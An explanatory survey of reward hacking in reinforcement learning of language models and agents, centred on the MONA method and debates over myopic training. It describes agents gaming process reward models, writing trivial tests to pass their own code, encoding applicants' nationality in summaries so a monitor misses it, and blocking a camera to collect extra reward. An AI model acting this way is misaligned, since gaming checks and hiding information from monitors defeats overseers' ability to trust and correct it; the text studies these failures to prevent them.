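DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, with GRPO and simple rules that checked the final answer and its format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning, whether outcome-based or process-based, because these are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them also takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. The developers did use learned rewards to train R1 for helpfulness, which no rule can check. They limited these rewards to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because they found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

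DeepSeek tried process reward models (PRMs) early in the R1 project but dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the history of R1 from DeepSeek's publications, lists three reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned PRM also "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs repeated retraining.

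"Inevitably" may be too strong, given the gains that Wang and Setlur and their colleagues reported, but later experiments did find such hacking. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes three forms of it:

- Models appended an unrelated problem that they had already solved. The reward model judged that problem instead and gave a perfect score, while accuracy on test problems fell to almost zero.
- When the reward included the share of correct steps, models split simple operations into many small ones. A solution with 8 correct steps out of 10 scores 0.8, but ten more trivial steps raise this to 0.9.
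- Under another averaging rule, models put the whole solution into one step to score 1 out of 1.

Exact progress scores would remove the incentive to split steps, because a trivial step makes no progress however often the model repeats it. But they would not stop a model from appending solved problems if the reward model still judged the wrong problem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar problem with an evaluator model rewarded for writing critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training, the evaluator repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

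A PRM can also be badly wrong about a single step. In an example from *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025), a solution required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5. The PRM scored this impossible step 0.973, and the solution ended in a wrong answer. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on PRM scores can learn to exploit such systematic errors.

Other attempts failed without obvious hacking. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) divided reasoning into steps in several ways and scored the steps with language-model judges, rules and measures of uncertainty. None of these rewards worked for any of the three model sizes tested, on either of two datasets. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a program instead of learned scores to check each step against a formal specification.

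### Long agent tasks

Step scores are harder to define when a model uses tools or acts on websites. A line of algebra is right or wrong, but whether a web search was useful often depends on what happens afterward. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that developers therefore have to estimate an action's quality from eventual outcomes.

GRPO compares every action with the average result from the start of the task, so a sensible but failed attempt to recover from a hopeless position gets the same negative advantage as the mistake that created the position. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the language model reassess each step after the episode ends. With a seven-billion-parameter model, this improved success rates over GRPO by 7.7 per cent on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and by 13.8 per cent on ALFWorld, a set of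 text-based household tasks.

*TRACE* (2026) applies the idea of progress to tool calls. It estimates the value of the record before and after each call and credits the call with the difference. It needs neither a trained critic nor a PRM, and the rewards still depend on checking the final answer. On search tasks, models began to improve earlier than they did with a single reward at the end.

Trained critics have also come back into use. *VETTA* trains a critic that estimates values for both turns and tokens. It had a higher overall success rate than the compared methods, both with and without critics, on all four benchmarks tested, including WebShop and ALFWorld. The critic also performed well using only the early layers of a language model, which substantially reduced the time spent on it.

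### What the scores are fitted to

Most of these evaluators score single steps but learn from outcomes. A PPO critic learns from later rewards, and Math-Shepherd and *Rewarding Progress* use the results of sampled completions. If the outcome check is flawed, these scores can favour steps that exploit the flaw. For example, if a coding agent weakens a test and the share of completions that pass rises from 2 in 8 to 8 in 8, that step gets a progress score of +0.75. An annotator who reads the same step could mark it as wrong, whatever the test results. Because step scores built from outcomes can reward such exploits, Farquhar and colleagues' MONA excludes them.

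Uesato and colleagues had so few human labels that they started the PRM they trained on them from the parameters of their ORM, so it was not entirely independent of outcomes. Their annotators also had to look ahead, because a step counted as a major mistake not only if it contained false information but also if the model could no longer reach the correct solution without undoing it. They judged this by reading the step alongside a reference solution, without sampling what the model would do next.

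## Training on one step with a far-sighted overseer

A coding agent that weakens a test gains nothing until its code passes that test, perhaps several steps later. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) to keep an agent from learning such plans in training, even when its overseer would not recognise them as bad. MONA combines one-step training (γ = 0) with the overseer's approval of each action.

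MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy earns a high return and at least two of its steps are necessary but not sufficient on their own. It does not prevent single-step hacks, such as a chatbot flattering a user in one reply. Farquhar and colleagues still consider it progress if only single-step hacks remain, because an agent has fewer ways to mislead an overseer in one action than in ten, and one action usually does less damage. Over many steps, an agent can also tamper with the evidence about its later actions or reach situations no person has seen before. These assumptions are plausible, but the experiments do not test them.

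### The objective

In each state, the learner takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval. To train a neural network this way, the developer lets the agent play whole episodes, splits them into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each reward, and applies a standard policy-gradient update. The agent still experiences the consequences of its first action when it takes its second, but the reward for the second action doesn't affect the update for the first.

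Scoring single steps is not enough for this. For example, the version of GRPO that adds up a process reward model's scores still rewards an early step for helping later steps score well.

Farquhar and colleagues also describe a compromise called M-step myopia, in which the learner maximises

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴹ⁻¹r_M + approval at the end of the M steps

With M = 1 this is MONA, and when M covers the whole episode it is ordinary reinforcement learning. The formula resembles the k-step look-ahead of Sun and colleagues, with approval in place of a value estimate. Rewards beyond the M steps can still influence an action indirectly. With M = 2, for example, the credit for the first action depends on what the agent does in the second step, and the reward in the third step helps train that second action.

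The developer must also decide how much work counts as one step. A step should be small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and the agent can't do serious harm within it. In Filan's podcast interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner, who helped develop the method, suggested scoring an agent's approach to a research task after an hour of work, instead of scoring the result after a day.

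MONA's two optimality results are cases of the general theorems on greedy choice and policy improvement.

### Which incentives remain

Farquhar and colleagues describe the agent's incentives with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show what affects what. An agent has a "control incentive" over an event if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that event, to a number that training maximises. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state, which affects the state after it, and so on, and training maximises the total reward across all these steps. The agent therefore has a control incentive over all later states and rewards.

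MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has a control incentive over the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward and the approval, but not over any later state or reward. Later rewards therefore give the agent no incentive to disable a sensor, even if it knows how.

The proof follows from the graph, so it holds only if the graph is accurate. In particular, later events must not affect the approval. If the overseer waits to see how things turn out before scoring an action, later events do affect the approval, and the agent regains an incentive to influence them. According to a reply in the discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' own summary, the overseer can safely see the immediate result, which would help avoid simple mistakes such as approving a click on the wrong link.

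The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent's incentive to sway its overseer within a step, for instance by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. A developer may let the agent explain an action before the overseer scores it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this compatible with MONA but warn that it makes single-step hacking more likely.

### Writing tests, then code

Two of the three experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on tasks with two steps. Both methods received the same scores for each step. They differed only in whether the score for the second step also affected training on the first.

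In the first task, the model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was the share of tests it passed, minus 0.002 for every character. A separate set of reliable tests, not used in training, measured whether the code solved the problem. Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with each method, using 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation.

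The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They believe this affected how it explored and learned, which makes the task less like ordinary training of a coding agent.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agents got high scores on their own tests but did poorly on the reliable ones. After about 500 training steps, they typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, one agent tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. This code passed every test and was eight characters shorter than calling Python's sorting function, which also reduced its penalties by 0.016. Later in training, the agents switched to code that returned a constant.

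MONA agents scored lower on the tests they wrote themselves but higher on the reliable ones. On the sorting problem, the MONA agent simply sorted the list. The agents also tried writing easy tests during training, but the higher code score that followed did not reinforce that choice.

MONA removes the pressure to write easy tests but does not add pressure to write thorough ones. Filan asked why the agents did not write easy tests anyway, since easy tests can also be correct. Lindner said the scoring model probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The researchers did not try a score based only on correctness. If thorough and easy tests had scored the same, the outcome would have depended on the agents' habits before training.

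The agents could also cheat in a single step by writing code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. This happened occasionally with both methods. The penalty for long code outweighed any reward gained this way, but MONA itself did nothing to prevent it.

### Loan decisions

In the second task, the model read a made-up loan application and wrote a summary without the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the application based on the summary alone. A language-model monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

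Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1. An agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so a higher average was a sign that nationality had influenced its decisions.

All five agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this limit, although the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their summaries conveyed nationality in a form that the monitor did not detect. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, keeping the label for the correct decision the same, and these agents' scores fell sharply. The five MONA agents scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality had little effect on their scores.

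To test whether the agents had learned a multi-step hack or just learned to write summaries that would influence any reader, the researchers gave the summaries to an untrained copy of the model and compared its decisions with the agents' own. Early in ordinary training, the copy did almost as well as the agents, so their strategy needed little coordination between the two steps. Later, the agents did much better than the copy because they had learned to interpret their own summaries, so the strategy then depended on both steps.

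In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still concealed the information, so the penalty probably didn't cause the concealment. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model tended not to mention nationality before this training, and that the reward for correct decisions then led it to find another way to use the information.

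MONA agents made good decisions even though they had no direct incentive to include useful facts in their summaries. Lindner told Filan that the applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so the agent could repeat everything that seemed relevant. With long applications and a strict limit, he would expect worse decisions unless the approval also rewarded useful summaries.

### The blocked camera

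The third experiment used a much simpler agent in a grid of 16 cells, so Farquhar and colleagues could study longer tasks, with episodes of up to 50 steps. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and −0.01 for every step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but if the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in two and collect both rewards.

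Suppose pushing one box straight in takes 5 steps, while blocking the camera and then pushing in both boxes takes 20. The returns are 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and 2 − 0.20 = 1.80, so an agent that optimises the whole episode blocks the camera.

The researchers computed a policy that pushes in only one box and used its value function as the approval. In the example, a step towards the hole still leads to a return of 0.95, while a step in the wrong direction leads to 0.93 because the policy would then have to undo it. Blocking the camera only wastes time for a policy that would never push in a second box, so it gets no extra approval.

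With this approval and M = 1, the agent always pushed in a single box. As M increased, it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the hack took fewer steps. In the example, the second reward comes at step 20, so an agent that counts only ten steps gains nothing by preparing for it.

The researchers then added random noise to the approval. Even small errors can matter, because the approval for a right step and a wrong one differs by only 0.02 in the example. Some of the noise had a standard deviation of 0.9. The one-step agent got worse, but a longer horizon compensated for the bad approval by including the actual reward for the first box. Even with a lot of noise, the researchers found a horizon at which agents did the task well without blocking the camera. Lindner told Filan that a range of roughly 5 to 15 steps might work. The range narrows as noise increases, because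 the agent needs a longer horizon to do the task while the hack still takes the same number of steps.

Agents without any approval needed a longer horizon to do the task, but they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval. Approval mainly made the agents competent, while the short horizon protected against the hack. In a version with more boxes, blocking the camera could take one, two or three of them, and the safe horizon was longer when it took more. In practice, a developer would not know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

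Lindner described random noise as a fairly benign kind of error. An overseer that consistently favors actions that happen to set up a hack could be more dangerous, but the experiments did not include one.

Neural networks trained with PPO, ten times per method, gave similar results. Ordinary PPO learned to block the camera, and MONA learned to push in one box. MONA might have done this only by keeping agents from discovering the hack, so the researchers also started training from a policy that always hacked. MONA trained the hack away in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch.

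A further experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but always went back to normal bidding, as they did with MONA. The researchers attribute this result to the training set-up.

### When approval depends on outcomes

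In the loan task, an overseer can test how useful a summary is instead of guessing. A separate model reads the summary and makes a decision, and the overseer scores the summary by whether that decision was correct. The separate model is frozen during training, so the agent can't coordinate with its future self. Farquhar and colleagues tried this and still trained the agent on one step at a time.

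Multi-step hacking returned. The agent learned to write summaries that conveyed nationality to the frozen model, whose decisions then depended on it. Suppose the frozen model decides correctly 70 per cent of the time when given a neutral summary, and every time when given one that conveys nationality. The neutral summary scores 0.4 on average and the other scores 1, so a learner with γ = 0 chooses the summary that conveys nationality. An overseer who only read the two summaries and noticed nothing wrong with either would have no reason to prefer that one.

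One-step training thus prevented the hack only when the step's score did not already include the hack's payoff. However, in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, feedback based on simulated outcomes made chatbots more honest by correcting a single-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues argue that for future systems with superhuman abilities, it would be safer to stop such hacks in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools to evaluate single actions.

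### Six ways to build approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| Basis for the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer's forecast, assuming that the overseer would finish the task | The agent learns only steps that the overseer could build on |
| The overseer's forecast, assuming that the agent would finish the task | The overseer may misjudge the action |
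| A forecast by a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that a hack produces it |
| The outcome after the overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| The outcome after the AI finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator still earns approval |
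| The outcome of the agent's full run in the real environment | This is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect that the overseer's forecast of what the agent could achieve will often be the best choice, because people can recognise a good plan more easily than they can devise one and carry it out. Their two main language-model experiments used this kind of approval. They count the test with the frozen decision-maker as an example of the overseer finishing the task. Nobody has yet compared all six constructions in a realistic task.

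An overseer who relies on a prediction market can approve unsafe steps even without observing any outcome. In the loan task, traders might notice that a summary conveys nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would see only the high price and approve the summary. Filan, developing an objection that Richard Ngo had raised in 2020, pointed out that more foresight can make approval less safe. An overseer who doesn't see that a step prepares a hack has no reason to reward it, and one who understands the whole plan will reject it. But an overseer who can predict the high reward without understanding how the agent would get it may approve the step. Lindner agreed that this can happen but thought it less likely than either of the other cases.

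A critic trained by temporal-difference (TD) learning on the agent's own rewards belongs in the last row of the table. If the approval is γV(s′), with V from such a critic, the learner maximises r + γV(s′), as an ordinary actor-critic method does. Suppose the agent in the grid blocks the camera by chance and then pushes in both boxes. TD learning passes the second reward back from state to state until the critic's estimate for the first step towards blocking the camera is as high as 1.80, compared with 0.95 for the first step towards the hole, so a one-step learner blocks the camera.

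A critic trained on someone else's behaviour can be safer. If it learns only from recordings of the overseer doing the task, it estimates the outcome if the overseer finished the task, which puts it in the fourth row. The approval in the camera experiment was this kind of value function. It was calculated from the rewards of a policy that pushes in only one box, and a critic could have learned the same numbers by TD learning from that policy's behaviour. It was safe because that policy never takes advantage of a blocked camera. The frozen model in the loan task, by contrast, did respond to the information in the summaries. Whether a critic is safe therefore depends on whether the policy whose returns it estimates would complete the hack.

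Several evaluators used to train language models are also in the lower half of the table, including Math-Shepherd and VinePPO, which rely on sampled completions. Farquhar and colleagues name Math-Shepherd among the methods that MONA rules out. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents for long tasks, nearly all current work on step-level feedback tries to avoid using human labels for individual steps. Developers who replace those labels with scores computed from outcomes get cheaper, more plentiful feedback but lose MONA's protection.

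### Learned approval in the camera task

The approval in the camera experiment came from an exact calculation, which is impossible in most real tasks. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this calculation with a learned estimate. One classifier predicted the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and another predicted the probability that it would lead to the hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

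Heath compared the best result with the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released from their PPO experiments:

| | Ordinary PPO | MONA, exact approval | MONA, best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | released data | released data | new run |
| Hacking | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 1,536 |

The figures of 91.5 and 0 per cent come from the original experiment, not an independent replication. None of the runs with learned approval returned to frequent hacking, but most of the agents in those runs failed to do the task at all. Training lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, and most settings had only one run. The best run had about 0.15 per cent of the original training. An agent that can barely push one box into a hole has little opportunity to block a camera and push in two. Heath acknowledges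 that longer training might produce either competent agents or renewed hacking.

The second classifier also needs examples of the hack to learn from, but MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise the hack. So even a successful long run wouldn't show how well learned approval works against a hack nobody has identified.

### Costs and use

MONA agents give up effective strategies that no overseer would approve in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, and the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and the researchers think a MONA agent would have had great difficulty learning it. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure, because commentators found the move unusual but did not dismiss it, and a panel of experts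 with time to think might have approved it. He suggested training a Go program one move at a time on a good amateur's value estimates and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner liked the idea, which would test how much performance MONA gives up in a game where the reward is reliable.

A shorter horizon is also not guaranteed to make hacking less likely. An action that prepares a hack may look good for other reasons, much as the short-sighted agent in the 91 and −91 example takes the better path by luck. Lindner said the researchers had looked for assumptions that would support a general guarantee but found none that satisfied them.

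Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they considered reward hacking in those systems still detectable. They advised developers to improve monitoring first, except when a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't fully trust the monitor. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a weak monitor can teach an agent to evade the monitor, which they compare to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic.

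Lindner considers standard reinforcement learning from human feedback already close to MONA, since developers commonly train chatbots on ratings of single responses. The difference would matter more for agents that take many steps, because developers often reward those agents for the final result.

In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) present MONA as part of Google DeepMind's research into keeping AI systems' long-term plans understandable to people. They do not report using it in a product, and no laboratory is publicly known to have trained a released model with it. In the discussion of their summary, one of the researchers was asked for tests on more ordinary tasks and replied that the core team had moved on to other work and hoped that others would run them.

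## Is an agent short-sighted if its evaluator is not?

MONA trains an agent on one step at a time, but the overseer considers later steps when giving approval. Researchers call such training "myopic". They also use the word for scores, ways of reasoning and behaviour, and an agent can be myopic in one of these respects but not in the others.

### Four meanings of "myopic"

| What is myopic | Meaning | Example in state S |
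|---|---|---|
| Credit | Each action gets credit only for its own score | γ = 0 |
| Score | The score leaves out later events | Left scores 1 and right scores 0 |
| Reasoning | The agent doesn't consider distant consequences | It looks up two numbers and picks the larger |
| Behaviour | The agent takes a small reward now and misses a larger one later | It goes left |

An agent with a correct table of Q* values reasons short-sightedly in S, because it only compares 1 with 8.1, but it goes right and collects the 10. TD-Gammon 1.0 also looked no further than the current roll and still played long games well. Conversely, an agent can work out a good long plan and then act on something else.

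A score can reflect either predictions of later events or the events that actually happened. The agent can change the score by influencing those events only when the score reflects what happened.

### Does one-step training change how an agent reasons?

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that one-step training has no clear safety benefit and makes capable agents harder to train. He compared an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward with one trained with γ = 0 on the Q* values of the same reward. If the one-step agent visits S often, it can memorise that going right there scores 8.1. In an unfamiliar state, it has to estimate the scores, which it can do better by working out where each action leads. Planning therefore helps both agents, and Ngo saw no reason why training would encourage it in only one of them.

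Ngo also pointed out that any set of one-step scores can be converted into a long-horizon reward with the same optimal policies. Alex Turner, who studies why AI agents might seek power, objected that this is true even of random scores. If an agent always takes the action with the highest random score, the conversion produces a reward for which this behaviour is optimal, but nobody would expect the agent to seek power. Turner argued that most rewards have optimal policies that seek power, and every policy is optimal for some reward, yet most policies don't seek power. To predict what approval leads to, we have to know how the overseer decides what to approve. This objection weakens the general argument from the conversion, but not the comparison with Q*, where the scores come from a known reward.

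Turner also doubted that many separate approvals would add up to a dangerous plan. Ngo answered that the approvals aren't separate if the overseer bases them all on the same kind of forecast. Turner then realised he had been thinking about myopic reasoning while Ngo was talking about myopic training.

Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, cared more about whether the agent reasons myopically. He hoped that a agent reasoning this way would not deceive its developers during training to achieve a later goal, and he found it plausible that non-myopic training could also produce myopic reasoning. Rohin Shah, who later worked on MONA, defended one-step training but agreed with Ngo that it wasn't particularly likely to lead to myopic reasoning.

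### When a forecast misleads the overseer

Ngo's other main argument was about how much the overseer has to understand. To train a Go program like AlphaGo in the ordinary way, developers only need to know who won. Ngo estimated that AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to understand the merits of each move in advance. Shah accepted that this requirement is a serious handicap where people can specify the reward correctly.

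An overseer who can predict outcomes well enough to train a capable agent may be open to manipulation through those predictions. Ngo imagined an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans a sequence of paragraphs containing pro-AI propaganda. To score the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book, reads the propaganda there and is swayed by it. The overseer then gives the first paragraph a higher score, which reinforces the planning that produced it.

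The overseer might avoid this by predicting only roughly what comes next. But Ngo argued that an overseer with only a rough prediction could not reward useful plans that depend on details. An overseer training an agent to build a rocket has to foresee which nuts and bolts it will need months later. Ngo thought engineering generally depends more on exact details than persuasion does, so a forecast detailed enough for the rocket would probably also be detailed enough to reproduce the propaganda.

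The example does not contradict the theorem about MONA's incentives, because a forecast of the propaganda sways the overseer before the agent has written any.

When Filan put this argument to David Lindner, Lindner agreed that a policy that manipulates the overseer could be optimal under MONA. But he said training was unlikely to find it, because an agent would have to plan the manipulation before training could reinforce it. Filan then described a case that requires no planning. An AI that designs chemicals happens to make one that is slightly intoxicating. The overseer imagines taking it, predicts giving it a thumbs up while intoxicated, and so gives it a thumbs up now. Each small increase in the effect then gets a little more approval. Lindner had no answer to this case and said the question was how likely such cases are.

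Filan's other example was an AI that sets up a second optimiser, such as a program or a company. The overseer can correctly predict that the second optimiser will meet its target, even when it cannot foresee how. Lindner said that approving the AI's action on this basis makes today's score reflect the future outcome, and that he had no general method for designing approval that avoids this.

Hubinger pointed out that imitation avoids the problem in the novel example. In his version, training scores only how closely the agent's output matches what the overseer would have written. The overseer never judges where the agent's paragraph leads, so writing one that prepares for propaganda doesn't raise the agent's score unless the overseer would have written it too. Ngo accepted this but doubted that agents trained by imitation could compete with others. He also asked why imitation would produce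 an agent that tries to match the overseer instead of one that pursues the overseer's goal. Hubinger had noted that the two differ when the agent being imitated uses Q-learning, because an imitator copies its odd habits and an agent that pursues the same reward directly doesn't.

Ngo saw one difference between one-step and ordinary training. If an agent can alter its own feedback, ordinary training teaches it to seek out states where it can do so, while one-step training does not. He didn't expect this to matter much, because altering the training code is so hard that an agent would rarely do it by accident, and one that succeeded would probably have wanted to tamper already.

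### Semi-myopia

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an overseer can avoid long-range forecasts by waiting for results. Suppose an agent sends an email. The overseer can give a reward of 0 when the agent sends it and a high reward when a good answer arrives. Training then also reinforces sending the email. With γ = 0, the later reward would not reinforce sending the email, so the overseer has to score that action directly.

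Shah suggested letting the agent finish, looking at everything that happened, and then scoring each action separately. Most deep reinforcement learning algorithms already wait until the end of an episode before they use its rewards, so they would need no change. Ngo called this "semi-myopia", in which credit is still myopic but the scores depend on real outcomes. One advantage he saw is that if an agent changes its plan as soon as the overseer pays closer attention, the original plan was probably manipulative, and the overseer can go back and give it a low score.

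The disadvantage of waiting to score actions is that training can again reward manipulation. If ten actions together mislead the overseer into thinking that the final state is wonderful, the overseer will give all ten a high score, just as ordinary training would reinforce them through a reward at the end. Shah agreed that an overseer worried about manipulation over a certain number of steps shouldn't wait that many steps before scoring. Ngo acknowledged that he had confused scoring an action by its later consequences with rewarding those consequences when they occur, and he revised his argument.

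In the shopping and loan experiments, scoring by outcomes helped where the outcome exposed a chatbot's false claims, but hurt where the agent could improve the outcome by cheating.

### Are errors in approval less dangerous than errors in reward?

Shah mainly defended one-step training by arguing that small errors in a reward can make catastrophic behaviour optimal, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. His example was a racing game in which an AI-controlled boat went round in circles to collect points. He said that a person judging each action would not have approved of the circling.

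The earlier example gives this claim some support. Suppose that going left in S still gives 1 but leads into an endless corridor that should have no rewards, and that the designer mistakenly gives 0.8 for every step in the corridor. With γ = 0.9, going left is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, just above the 8.1 for going right, so an ordinary learner goes left. If an overseer overrates going left by the same 0.8, that action scores only 1.8, and a one-step learner still goes right. The ordinary learner is misled because errors in rewards add up along a path, while an error in approval must exceed the action gap in a single state to change the learner's choice there.

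But in the worst case, errors in rewards and errors in Q* scores do equal harm. In T, waiting has a Q* value of 8.1 and going on to U has 9. If the designer mistakenly gives a reward of 1 for each wait, waiting forever has a return of 10, so an ordinary learner never leaves T. If an overseer overrates waiting by 1, waiting scores 9.1, so a one-step learner never leaves either. In general, the same bound on lost return applies whether the errors of at most ε are in the rewards or in the Q* scores.

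Shah's claim therefore depends on which errors people make and whether they notice them. A person would probably stop approving after the agent had waited a hundred times, while a fixed reward function would keep rewarding it. Ngo replied that a developer who watches that closely could also correct the reward. He imagined an overseer who approves of any action expected to bring in more berries. The agent would then learn to gain power, since power helps it collect berries. Shah answered that the overseer would disapprove once they saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo thought a developer who noticed this could penalise it equally well through the reward function.

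The two agreed on the source of their disagreement. Shah believed that people can judge actions without estimating their consequences, at least if the overseer is more capable than the agent. He hoped to keep the overseer more capable than the agent by having AI systems assist it, for instance by having two of them debate in front of a human judge. He conceded that an overseer less capable than the agent would probably have to focus on consequences, in which case he would not expect one-step training to generalise much better than ordinary training.

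Abram Demski, another researcher in the discussion, thought the label "myopic" was of little use if it covered an agent trained with γ = 0 to copy a Q-learning agent, since the copy would behave much like the original. He proposed reserving "myopic training" for methods in which small errors in the scores don't lead to large errors in outcomes. For example, he would accept independent mistakes in separate answers, but not a wrong conclusion about human values that affects many other answers. He didn't know how to define this precisely.

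A bootstrapping critic does poorly by Demski's standard because its errors spread from state to state. A person's direct scores can fail in a similar way. If the person uses a mistaken belief about U in every forecast, the same error appears in the scores for S, T and U.

### Learned look-ahead in a chess network

Experiments can show whether networks trained on far-sighted scores learn to look ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. Leela normally combines this network with a search program that tries out continuations, but the researchers used the network alone.

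Leela's training resembles one-step training with a far-sighted evaluator. For each position, the network learns to match how often a search explored each possible move. The target concerns only the current move, but the search that produces it looks ahead. The resemblance isn't exact, because most of the network also feeds a second output that learns to predict the result of the game.

Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. They made a small change to each position, such as adding a piece, and copied Leela's internal activity for one square from the changed position into the original. When that square was where the third move would end (the solver's second move, after the opponent's reply), the probability Leela gave to the correct first move fell sharply, on average by the equivalent of a drop from 50 to 13 per cent. Copying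 the activity for other squares had much smaller effects, except for squares directly involved in the change or the first move.

A simple classifier could also predict the third move's destination from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent from an untrained network's activity. These results show that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. They don't show that it compares several lines of play. The puzzles were also unusually likely to require look-ahead.

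In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found positions in which the same network looks ahead correctly but plays the wrong move. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. The network still represented the later moves of the solution. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, its estimate of the winning chances was higher after the right move than after the move it played.

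Most of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the network usually chose a quieter move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted its activity to weaken its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. The training target did not cause the original errors, since it would have put almost all its weight on the solution. An agent can therefore reason far ahead and still act short-sightedly.

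### Planning without a built-in planner

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game without a built-in model of how its actions change the board. They counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

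Simple classifiers could predict from the agent's internal activity which squares it would later step onto and in which directions it would push each box. Together these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended the routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps at the start of a level, its plans became more accurate.

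The researchers then changed the plans directly. In specially designed levels, they altered the agent's activity to represent a longer route than it would normally take. Changes to the last layer made the agent walk the longer route in 98.8 per cent of attempts and push a box along a longer route in 80.6 per cent. Random changes of similar size had these effects in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of attempts, respectively.

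*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this kind of planning in a Sokoban network. Some of the network's connections encode how each action changes a position, so it learned part of a model of the game without being given one. When a route meets an obstacle, negative signals travel back along the route and remove its last few steps, which lets another route replace them.

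These Sokoban agents show that a network can learn to plan when planning helps its score, even if the developers don't build in a planner. Ngo's argument depends on this being possible. But the agents learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, so they don't show that γ = 0 would also produce planning. The chess network is closer to Ngo's case of a one-step target that contains foresight.

An agent whose goals really end after one step may need much less knowledge. *General agents contain world models* (2025), a theoretical paper on what an agent's choices reveal about its environment, includes a theorem about agents that must reach a goal immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent always acts optimally, its policy does not usefully narrow down the probabilities that an action will lead from one state to another. The agent only has to know which action is best for each immediate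 goal. The theorem does not cover an agent whose score includes a forecast of later events.

### How far ahead language models plan

Language models learn to predict the next token, but their training isn't strictly one-step. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023) that the usual design encourages a model to use some of its computation on one token to help predict later ones. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) compares two explanations for why a model's activity contains information about later text. The model may prepare information specifically for later tokens, or the information that helps with the current token may also happen to help later. A model trained on artificial data learned to prepare. For ordinary text, the second explanation fitted better, especially in small models, but preparation mattered more in larger ones.

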